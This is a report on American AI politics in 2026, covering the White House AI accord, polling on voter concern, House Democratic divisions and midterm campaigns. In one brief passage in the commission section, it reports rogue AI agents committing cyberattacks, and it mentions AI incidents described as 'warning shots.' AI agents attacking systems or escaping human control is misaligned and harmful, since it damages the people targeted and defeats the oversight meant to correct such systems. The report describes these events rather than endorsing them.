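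It is unclear what, if anything, House Democrats decided about AI at their meeting on Tuesday, September 15. The Associated Press's account of the obstacles to a slowdown, which ABC News carried just after midnight that night, covers Trump's resistance, competition and the profit motive but does not mention the meeting. At most, the Democrats could have agreed on a message or a set of principles.

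### The White House accord

Trump had dinner with Amodei on Sunday, September 27. He still opposed a slowdown and argued that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026).

Two days later Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump's administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, and an executive order that day told federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

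The dates came later, on December 3, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and it is unclear what the auditors will check in the meantime.

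On outside checks and talks with China, Trump's policy had moved closer to Amodei's plan by November than his comments in Ireland had suggested it would. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the accord advocated steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators, who had by then started work at Anthropic. He also praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which came with President Xi Jinping's state visit in September.

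This weakened the simplest Democratic argument, that Trump was doing nothing about AI safety, five weeks before the midterms. Democrats could still argue that the accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Jeffries had made the same objection to an earlier Trump order. It is a good objection, but it is harder to fit into a campaign speech because a candidate has to explain why signed commitments are not enough. Jeffries and Trump also still disagreed about pace. Jeffries had called for a slowdown, while the commitments due in December and January concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls.

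Amodei's later position supports the Democrats on the need for a law. Although Anthropic is one of the six companies, his November essay outlined federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, so he does not go nearly as far as Sanders.

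## What polls showed about voters and AI

By September 2026, Democrats who wanted to campaign on AI could cite many polls in which most Americans said they were worried about it. Pollsters also ask whether people want the government to regulate AI and which party they trust on it. They try to measure salience too, meaning how much an issue affects a person's vote, because a parent who is very worried about chatbots may still vote based on grocery prices.

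Nearly all of this polling predates September, so it cannot show how voters reacted to Coxon's resignation or Amodei's call for a slowdown.

### Whether concern had grown

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults on June 22–28 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. The margin of error was plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

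Most of the growth in concern about AI since Pew began asking this question in 2021 came in 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37 percent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. The figure jumped to 52 percent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed within two points of that since.

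People under 30 are the exception, with the share who are concerned rising from 39 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) found in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* that registered voters under 30 already preferred a Democrat for Congress by 47 to 24 percent. A campaign on AI might get more of them to vote, but Democrats may gain less than the rise in concern suggests because fewer of them are left to win over.

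Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that adults had become more pessimistic about AI's effects on daily life and jobs. Fifty-five percent expected AI to make their daily lives worse on balance, up from 44 percent in April 2025. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent over the same period. The telephone poll surveyed 1,397 adults on March 19–23, 2026, and had a margin of error of 3.3 points.

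Gallup and Bentley University found a similar change. Nearly four in 10 adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that attitudes had been improving until then.

Public skepticism had grown, mostly because more people expected AI to eliminate jobs or do harm generally. The size of the worried majority depends a lot on how the question is asked. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80 percent were concerned about AI, far more than in Pew's, but Quinnipiac did not offer Pew's option of "equally concerned and excited." More than half of that 80 percent were only "somewhat" concerned.

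### Support for regulation

Quinnipiac asked whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not." Seventy-four percent said it was not, compared with 69 percent in April 2025. Chance could explain much of the five-point change between polls of this size, so the safer conclusion is that support for regulation was high in both polls.

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adult citizens, conducted from June 16 to July 19. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68 percent said too little and 8 percent said too much. In the center's February and March survey, 65 percent had said too little, which is not a significant difference.

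The Center Square, a news service, got a much lower figure in its June 1–4 poll of 2,585 respondents. Among registered voters, 45 percent said there was too little regulation, 13 percent said too much and 23 percent said about the right amount. Almost a fifth gave none of these answers, while nearly everyone in the Annenberg survey picked one. People without a firm opinion probably account for part of the gap between the two polls. Voters who wanted more regulation still outnumbered those who wanted less by more than three to one.

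People who want more AI regulation may not have a particular law in mind. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, *AI Topline* (2026), 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, 15 percent preferred the states and 33 percent were not sure. Supporters of preemption could cite those figures, but people can want Washington to lead without wanting it to block state laws.

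In an early 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. This distrust is a problem for Democrats even when voters share their goal of expanding public control over AI.

Trump's main argument against a slowdown, that China might overtake the United States, did not persuade most voters in two polls. Balara (2025) reported a December Fox News poll in which eight in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI and two in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported that most voters in an April survey chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Change Research works for Democratic and progressive clients, but its result was similar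 to Fox's.

However, Americans also care about leading in AI. *What the public really thinks about AI*, a December 2025 essay, cites a Gallup poll in which 79 percent called it important for the United States to have the world's most advanced AI. Voters can want both safety and the lead, but Republican candidates had strong reason to campaign on a choice between them.

### Differences between the parties

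Voters in both parties were anxious about AI, as the Times had noted, but they differed more in how strongly they felt than in their views on regulation. In March, Gallup (2026) also found a wide gap between the parties in how much people worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University, March) | 49% | 42% | 28% |
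| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University, March) | 78% | 73% | 61% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac University, March) | 70% | 65% | 61% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University, March) | 88% | 80% | 59% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 69% | 53% | 54% |
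| Worry a great deal about data centers' environmental impact (Gallup, March) | 56% | 51% | 27% |

Most Republicans wanted more AI regulation than a Republican president and Congress were providing. This is the best evidence in the polls of an opening for Democrats, because it suggests that a Democrat could raise the subject in a conservative district without alienating voters. But people seldom leave their party over a minor concern, and only 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI.

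The parties may also have been moving apart. An earlier Pew article was headlined *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By May 2026, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats, according to a Harris poll reported in Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026). Axios suggested that Trump's enthusiasm for AI might be reassuring some Republicans. If so, a loud Democratic campaign against AI could speed up the split, and the party could lose the cross-party agreement it hoped to use.

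### Jobs, children, data centers and catastrophe

Pew found in June that 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among people under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 percent. Workers were less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier but less than half the share who expected fewer jobs overall. This gap helps explain why many people who expect job losses don't vote on the issue.

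People worried about AI's effect on children's safety, a subject Obama raised, about as much as its effect on jobs. The Annenberg center asked whether AI would have a positive or negative impact in 13 areas and subtracted the negative answers from the positive ones. Children's safety online scored minus 50 points and employment minus 46. Only personal privacy and data security scored lower, at minus 63, and only medical research had a positive score, at plus 41. Quinnipiac found that 64 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54 percent in 2025.

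In the Annenberg center's two surveys, the share of people who said they would oppose new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in the summer, the largest change on any AI question. Opposition was almost as common among heavy AI users (60 percent) as among people who never used AI (64 percent).

Other pollsters had found more opposition earlier. In March, Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data center in their community by 65 to 24 percent. That month, Gallup found that seven in 10 people were opposed, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Much of the difference is probably because Annenberg let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, which a quarter of them did in the summer. The 70 percent figure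 that candidates quoted included some people who had no strong view.

When Quinnipiac gave opponents of data centers three possible reasons for their view, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes a poll in which nearly a third of people who would support a local data center changed their minds if it cost households $5 a month. At $50 a month, only a third of the supporters were left. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 people with more encouraging results for builders. Many were willing to accept slightly higher bills, and many said they knew little about data centers.

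Catastrophic risk is much harder to find in the polls. Quinnipiac's release covers schools, health care, military targeting, political ads and AI bosses, but not the danger of people losing control of AI. The Fox News question about a "careful approach" comes closer because it mentions managing risks to the country, but a respondent could have been thinking of scams or layoffs. Tokenfeed's *AI is eating jobs. Voters have other things on their mind* summarizes an Ipsos poll in which more than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI for economic stability and public safety, and wanted development to slow down. This result shows broad support for the slowdown Jeffries would call for in September, but it does not show whether voters feared a rogue system. A party could easily mistake anger about power bills for support for tests on frontier models.

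### Worried voters who name other issues

In a Pew survey of 3,554 adults on July 6–12, Daniller and colleagues found that 49 percent were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, slightly more than the 44 percent who were very concerned about people being unable to find work.

In its *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026), Pew Research Center also asked a random half of the sample, 1,793 people, to say in their own words what "one issue" they would most like to hear congressional candidates in their district talk about. Staff sorted the answers into groups. Two percent named technology or AI. Twenty-seven percent named an economic issue, including 14 percent who mentioned the cost of living, wages or affordability. Another 27 percent had no answer.

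Out of 1,000 adults matching these results, about 490 would be very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but only about 20 would most want to hear about technology or AI. Even if all 20 were among the very concerned, about 96 percent of that group would have named a different issue or none. Among adults who named an issue, the share choosing technology or AI is still only about 3 percent.

An open question may understate AI's importance because people must think of it unprompted. When Pew gave the other half of the sample a list of issues, 19 percent chose health care, compared with 4 percent who named it unprompted. AI was not on that list. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), from a May poll of 1,500 people in contested districts, did list AI, but only 1 percent chose it, compared with 16 percent for inflation and the cost of living and 15 percent for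 government corruption.

Gallup has asked Americans for decades, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In its July poll of 1,200 adults, fewer than 0.5 percent named the advancement of computers and technology (Gallup, 2026). The margin of error was four points, so small changes mean little. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts technology at 1 percent in September, the month of Obama's remarks, compared with 30 percent for the government or poor leadership, 13 percent for inflation and 10 percent for immigration. Interviewing began on September 1, before the alarm, so the poll may have caught only part of the reaction.

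The figure was only slightly higher when people could name several issues. In December 2025, AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked people to name five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Only 3 percent mentioned technology, AI or social media, according to *What the public really thinks about AI*. The essay also cites a Navigator poll in which 7 percent put AI among their top five issues.

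Two percent could matter in a close race. If voters in a House district resembled Pew's sample of adults, 2 percent of 300,000 voters would be 6,000 people. But AI would affect the result only if it changed how they voted or whether they voted. In Pew's survey, 86 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans already planned to support their own party's candidate. A campaign that spent most of its advertising on AI would mainly reach people who wanted to hear about other issues.

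Candidates can get around this by connecting AI to an issue that voters already care about. Fifty-four percent of Pew's respondents were very concerned about the price of electricity, so a candidate in a district with a planned data center can reach far more people by talking about power bills than by talking about superintelligence. This is sensible campaigning, but it weakens the case for AI oversight afterwards, because a member of Congress who won by promising lower electricity bills cannot easily claim that voters asked for safety tests on frontier models.

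### Which party voters trusted on AI

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. By comparison, Democrats led Republicans by 14 points on health care.

For *Party Handling of Issues* (2026), YouGov asked 1,086 adult citizens on June 3–7 which party handled each of 28 issues better. On AI, Democrats and Republicans tied at 17 percent, while 32 percent of respondents thought the two parties were about the same and 34 percent were not sure. Both of the latter shares were the highest for any issue on the list. Democrats led by 20 points on health care and by 10 on inflation.

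Fewer voters appeared undecided in a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters, taken April 17–20. Asked which party would handle AI better, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Only about 3 percent did not pick a party, so most of those without a real preference must have chosen one anyway, probably the party they usually support. YouGov's question is therefore a better guide to how many people had made up their minds. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from February 27 to March 3, also found little trust in either party on AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). In that poll, 57 percent said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34 percent said the opposite.

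Democrats could treat these results as an opening, because Republicans had no clear advantage on AI and two-thirds of the public preferred neither party. But Democrats had been out of power for more than a year while concern about AI was high, and they had not gained voters' trust. Unhappiness with Trump's approach would not be enough to give Democrats a lead.

### Who paid for the polls

Groups with an interest in AI policy produce some of the polling on it. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), from the progressive project Navigator Research, reported strong support for more regulation at similar levels in both parties. It also reported that only 1 percent of voters chose AI as their issue. That finding is especially believable because it does not help anyone who wants Democrats to run on AI.

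A survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that majorities supported government rules for AI, independent testing and advancing American AI. The project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, promotes American leadership in technology, so it might prefer a survey that asks about leadership as well as safety. But the results on regulation resemble those of Pew, Quinnipiac and the Annenberg center.

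Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, asked 1,033 registered voters on June 19–22 how much they had seen, read or heard about various subjects. Forty-eight percent said they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 36 percent for health care costs and access. The question measured only how much news people noticed, so the result does not show that AI mattered more to voters than health care. The firm also did not use a random sample.

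### How strategists read the polls

Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought Democrats were being "overly cautious." In *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, he told Axios it was "a big strategic error" for the party not to be the one "owning" AI. He imagined Vice President JD Vance becoming the first major presidential candidate, apart from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, to support a data center moratorium, which would make Democrats who followed look slow. On this view, a party should claim an issue while voters are still undecided about whom to trust on it, and the YouGov and Pew figures suggest that voters were still undecided about AI in 2026.

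Sanders and Schneier also expected AI to matter more to voters as investment and its effects on society grew. They saw an opportunity for candidates of either party to oppose AI's harms, but admitted that arguments about human dignity and authenticity had so far mattered little in politics. They thought data centers mattered more, at least locally. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* gives some support to their populist approach. In June 2026, 52 percent of voters saw big technology companies as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 percent said the reverse. In 2019, 58 percent had named big government and 35 percent big technology companies.

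The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, claimed more than the polls support. Its campaign guide, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, told candidates that discussing AI would address "a top-of-mind issue for American voters." The guide supports this with figures on worry about jobs, opposition to data centers and demand for safety testing, which measure concern and support for regulation. But in polls that asked people what was on their minds, 1 to 3 percent named AI.

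Others preferred to keep AI behind prices and health care. Jeffries seemed to agree, since he had left AI off his list of priorities on ABC. Tokenfeed concluded that Americans had significant concerns about AI but had chosen, for now, not to make it a campaign issue. *What the public really thinks about AI* adds that a party could hardly be anti-AI "without reservations" when most Americans also wanted the country to lead in the technology. Lauren Feiner of the Verge wrote in *AI backlash is coming for elections* that AI's role in the midterms was unclear.

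The cautious strategists had the better evidence for the 2026 campaign. Democrats led on health care and, in YouGov's poll, on inflation, and voters ranked both issues far above AI. Carlson's argument is stronger for 2028, the election he was discussing and the one for which Obama told candidates to make AI central. Democrats had less than eight weeks after the fundraiser to build trust on AI before the midterms, but would have two more years before the presidential election.

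## The Democrats' disagreements over AI before the election

Democrats already had many AI proposals when Obama told them they needed a plan. According to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), the party was choosing in January between a friendlier approach to innovation and a populist message about workers, tech billionaires and data centers. It still had not chosen by September. House Democrats had worked on AI with Republicans in the previous Congress. When that effort ended, Jeffries assigned the issue to a commission of House Democrats, which did not expect to have a policy for him until the end of 2026.

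### The bipartisan task force

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Johnson said he and Jeffries had set it up to keep America ahead in the technology, according to the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). The task force published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations in December 2024, less than three weeks before that Congress ended. That left any major law based on them to the next Congress, which passed none.

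Jeffries blamed Trump, saying he believed House Republicans "were ordered to kill it" because Trump wanted to dominate the issue and thought AI "could be the new crypto for him" (Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, *Leader Jeffries at CNBC CEO Summit*, 2026). He gave no evidence of an order in the published excerpts.

Obernolte's actions give Jeffries's account some support. He asked Republican leaders for a special committee to draft legislation, according to a news summary in *Artificial Intelligence*, by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In September 2025 his staff told Axios that he was still writing a bill based on the task force's recommendations. Since the Republican who knew the subject best wanted to continue the work, the obstacle was probably more senior Republicans.

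The task force had also said it was unreasonable to expect immediate action from Congress, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. That may explain a slow start in 2025, but it doesn't explain why the two parties stopped working together.

### The House Democratic commission

Jeffries announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on December 9, 2025. Its co-chairs were Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrats on two committees that handle technology, joined them ex officio. The commission would meet throughout 2026 and develop "policy expertise" with the "innovation community," other interested groups and House committees, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic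 Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025).

In that announcement, Jeffries wanted American AI companies to "continue to thrive" and Congress to stop "bad actors" from exploiting the technology, but he did not ask for a bill. He presented the danger as coming from people who misuse AI. Nine months later, he was calling for the developers themselves to slow down.

The Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog on corporate influence, and its allies immediately objected to the choice of leaders in a letter to Jeffries on January 8, 2026. They wrote that members so close to the industry would undermine Democrats' ability to champion AI regulation. Axios counted 11 groups behind the letter, though the posted copy lists 12.

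Some of the criticism was about money. According to Shaw and Moore's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025), Gottheimer, a former Microsoft employee, held stock worth up to tens of millions of dollars in technology giants that wanted to block state AI laws. Members of Congress disclose their holdings in ranges, so the true value could be much lower. Lofgren had received more money from the internet industry over her career than all but one other current House Democrat.

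The letter is more persuasive on the leaders' records in Congress. Gottheimer had helped introduce a bill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules, and Lofgren had sided with Google against an AI safety bill in California. Gottheimer had also said that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs." For groups that saw the states as the only governments regulating AI, this was a serious concession to make before negotiations had begun.

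Lieu replied that the commission wanted Congress to pass a federal standard. He asked the White House and the industry whether they would prefer rules from 17 states or from Congress. Foushee told Axios that the commission would try to spread AI's benefits to all Americans, and cited her own record on antitrust and civil rights.

In March, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of House members close to the unions, also pressed the commission to clearly oppose preemption and to include labor representatives whenever it sought outside advice. The commission's co-chairs then spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area meeting researchers, startup founders, labor experts and state officials, according to *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

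### The fight over Trahan's draft

The commission's most consequential decision before the election was to reject a draft national AI law from another Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The draft, which she and Obernolte released in early June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan described it as a way to meet the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation."

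The co-chairs rejected the draft the same day because it did "not meet the enormity of the moment," according to the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). The statement did not mention preemption, but many of the draft's other opponents did. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) names the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union among them.

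Trahan and Lieu disagreed about both what a law should contain and how to pass it. Trahan started with a Republican partner and accepted a provision that Republicans wanted. Lieu thought a bill needed agreement among members and outside groups first. "In Congress, you have to build a consensus," he said. He promised Jeffries a framework by the end of the year, for use once Democrats controlled the House.

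Neither approach had produced a law by September. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, favored preemption but did not support Trahan's draft either, saying he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation. Lieu could fairly say that Trahan's compromise had won over neither side. But he was asking Democrats to wait for a document that did not exist yet, and the delay would not hurt companies that preferred to have no rules.

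The commission's record only partly supports the accusation that it was too close to the industry. On preemption, it rejected a bill that Gottheimer's earlier comments suggested he might accept. On September 29, its co-chairs demanded information from five technology chief executives about rogue AI agents that were committing cyberattacks.

By then House Democrats agreed that AI safeguards were urgent. On September 16, 107 of them, about half the party's members, asked Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on the issue, according to Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026). Lieu and Trahan helped lead that effort. They also signed a letter in which ten members, including Obernolte and two other Republicans, called recent AI incidents "warning shots," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

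The same day, Lieu said a committee should consider the bipartisan bill on frontier models that Trahan and Obernolte had introduced in July, but he still held off on endorsing it.

### The progressive program

In late 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a data center moratorium, and most Democrats asked by reporters at the time rejected the idea, according to Axios. Ocasio-Cortez now leads the moratorium bill in the House. It would pause large new AI data centers until federal AI rules exist, according to the *AI index* on electionodds.live, a site that follows candidates through prediction markets.

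That condition connects local anger about data centers to the regulation of AI. Companies can currently build data centers while Congress debates AI regulation. Under the bill, companies that needed more computing power would have a strong reason to want Congress to reach an agreement.

Ocasio-Cortez focuses mostly on the local effects of data centers. Axios (2026) reported in May that she had held up jars of brown water at a congressional hearing. The water came from Morgan County, Georgia, where Meta had built a data center. The jars could not show what had made the water brown, but she also asked for investigations into data centers and water quality, which might identify the cause.

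Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and a possible presidential candidate, responded to the idea of a pause by saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wanted faster permits for energy projects and a requirement that big technology companies pay for upgrades to the energy system. Supporters of Ocasio-Cortez's bill could answer that federal AI rules come next, but they would still have to agree on those rules.

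A moratorium would also stop construction work. Union leaders want their members to build data centers, even though they worry about what AI will do to other jobs, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Existing data centers would keep running, and companies could still use them to train and release models without any new safety test, so a moratorium is at best a way to get AI oversight.

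Progressives had several ideas for workers. Ro Khanna's "Work for America" plan would hire a million people for public works and technology training. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed his own AI tax.

Sanders went much further in June, proposing a public fund that would own half of each major AI company. He argued that the public should own part of AI because people's writing, art and online posts had gone into building it. The government would have seats on the companies' boards and could block harmful decisions. The profits could pay for dividends or programs such as Medicare.

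Trump said he was also interested in giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. Lieu had criticized the Trump administration six months earlier for pushing government ownership onto technology companies, so the commission's leader and the best-known progressive were on opposite sides. The plan would also create a conflict of interest, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would profit when OpenAI released a model quickly but would also have to decide whether the model was safe.

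Sanders also wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety, while many centrists preferred to talk about beating China. "We will defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy," Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania said in September 2025, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025).

The two aims are compatible in principle because rivals can agree on a safety rule and keep competing, but a candidate who promises victory will find it harder to defend a treaty. By September 2026, support for international rules had spread beyond progressives. House Democrats were circulating a letter by Yassamin Ansari of Arizona that urged Trump to lead a global effort, according to Gold's *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (2026).

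### The Obama and Biden alumni

The American Innovation Policy Forum was trying to give the center-left a position of its own. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. Former senior officials from the White House and regulatory agencies would advise the group, and its fellows would start briefing lawmakers in the fall, according to Axios.

Roark explained the planned listening sessions with an example from Utah, where developers announced an enormous data center and later scaled back their plans. The governor had asked residents to save water during a heat wave in the same month. Roark thought projects like this went wrong when nobody consulted local people. He wanted the group to go beyond data centers and produce a national framework for AI regulation.

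Policymakers can learn from a listening session which local problem matters most, and Obama also wanted a public conversation. But people in Utah can't say much about how an outside inspector should test a frontier model, and when the forum started, it had not published its views on such testing or on preemption. Its timetable suited the 2028 race better than the midterms.

The forum also had competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had just lost a congressional primary, started a group to influence the party's response to AI. Another Democratic group began its own effort ten days after the midterms, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). If each publishes its own framework, the next presidential candidates will have several to choose from, but the party will be no closer to a single plan.

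### The possible 2028 candidates

Several governors who may run for president had courted the industry not long before. Axios (2026) reported in February that Shapiro, JB Pritzker of Illinois and Wes Moore of Maryland had offered data center builders tax breaks and other incentives but were backing away as voters turned against the projects.

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates whether they agreed with Sanders that AI chief executives should "stop building machines that humans cannot control." None endorsed the idea and only one answered directly. About half, including Kamala Harris, did not respond. Ocasio-Cortez's office pointed to her data center bill but would not comment on halting AI. Senators Cory Booker of New Jersey and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs.

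Coxon's resignation made it much harder for Democrats to stay silent on AI. By the night of September 9, at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, had replied to his post with calls for legislation, according to Beeton's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). More followed over the next ten days, as Colvin's *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) describes.

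| Possible candidate | Position in August (Axios) | Position in September (Beeton; Colvin) |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom | Did not respond | Signed two AI safety bills on September 9; on September 18, ordered faster work on independent oversight and "kill switches" |
| Pete Buttigieg | Did not respond | On September 13, called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation |
| Josh Shapiro | His administration attacked "irresponsible" data centers | On September 17, called for federal rules with independent, third-party oversight |
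| JB Pritzker | Had revoked data centers' tax breaks | On September 9, called for immediate action by the industry and Washington |
| Ro Khanna | Wanted to pause data center construction in three states | On September 9, called for a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models |
| Chris Murphy | Called talk of ethical AI "whitewash" | On September 9, called for regulation that lets research continue |
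| Mark Kelly | Opposed data centers in communities that don't want them | Planned a bill for a worker fund that AI companies would pay into |

Obama probably had little to do with most of these changes. Newsom, Pritzker, Khanna and Murphy acted the day before the fundraiser, and the public did not learn about Obama's remarks until September 13. Buttigieg gave his interview the same day. Shapiro's speech and Newsom's order came afterwards, but so did Amodei's call for a slowdown, which gave politicians a separate reason to speak.

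Shapiro's language changed the most. A year after promising to defeat China, he asked for federal rules that would "prioritize safety above all else." He had also signed an order on how his state uses generative AI, but the order does not bind the companies that develop it. He admitted that AI needed national and international leadership.

Kelly had proposed his fund earlier, in September 2025, when he told Axios that he had no immediate plans to introduce legislation. A year later, he promised to introduce a bill within a week.

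Two other senators made more specific proposals. Jon Ossoff of Georgia told a campaign rally that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and lead the world toward an AI treaty. Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who called AI a "true existential threat," wanted Senate Republicans to create a select committee on it.

Newsom and Lieu both favored a kill switch, a way for a company to shut down an AI system that has gone wrong. The idea is easy to explain to voters. According to another summary that Lieu's office posted, critics called the proposals political theater and said they might face serious technical problems and left liability questions open.

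In August, Axios described presidential hopefuls as struggling to say what they thought about AI. By October 30, Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for 2028, according to Mills and Curi's *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026).

### Agreement on safety, children and jobs

On safety, the Democrats who had taken a position mostly agreed that AI companies should not be the only ones checking their own models. Trahan's bill would require independent safety reviews, Shapiro and Newsom wanted independent oversight, and Khanna wanted the government to certify models before release. Lieu, Trahan and two other members of the House AI Caucus said voluntary self-audits were not enough. The Democrats disagreed over whether a federal law should override state rules and whether companies should keep developing more powerful models in the meantime.

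Democrats did not openly disagree about protecting children from AI, perhaps because fewer of them had offered details. Ocasio-Cortez co-sponsored a bill against AI deepfakes, and the January letter to Jeffries listed children among the people AI safeguards should protect. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, was more specific, proposing in May to keep AI tools away from elementary school students and ban companion chatbots for children under 16. If the party adopted her plan, parents and schools that like the tools would soon object, which would test how far Democrats agreed.

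Sanders and several Democrats wanted AI companies to pay for some of the harm to workers. Kelly would have them pay into a fund for union-led apprenticeships, Warren and Casar would tax them, and Sanders would take half their shares. The Labor Caucus wanted workers to have more power as well as more help, including stronger rights to organize and to bargain over how employers use AI. Congress could create Kelly's fund without strengthening those rights. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, had already complained to Axios of a "dearth of leadership" among elected officials on putting workers first.

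## AI, data centers and industry money in the midterm campaigns

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 without resolving their disagreements over AI. By December 4 they had 260 of the 435 House seats (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The last majority that large came in 1990, when Democrats took 267 seats. The two undecided races are in Louisiana, which holds runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

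Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They needed four for a majority. If the gain stays at seven and they lost none of their own seats, they and their independent allies will have 54 votes, six short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

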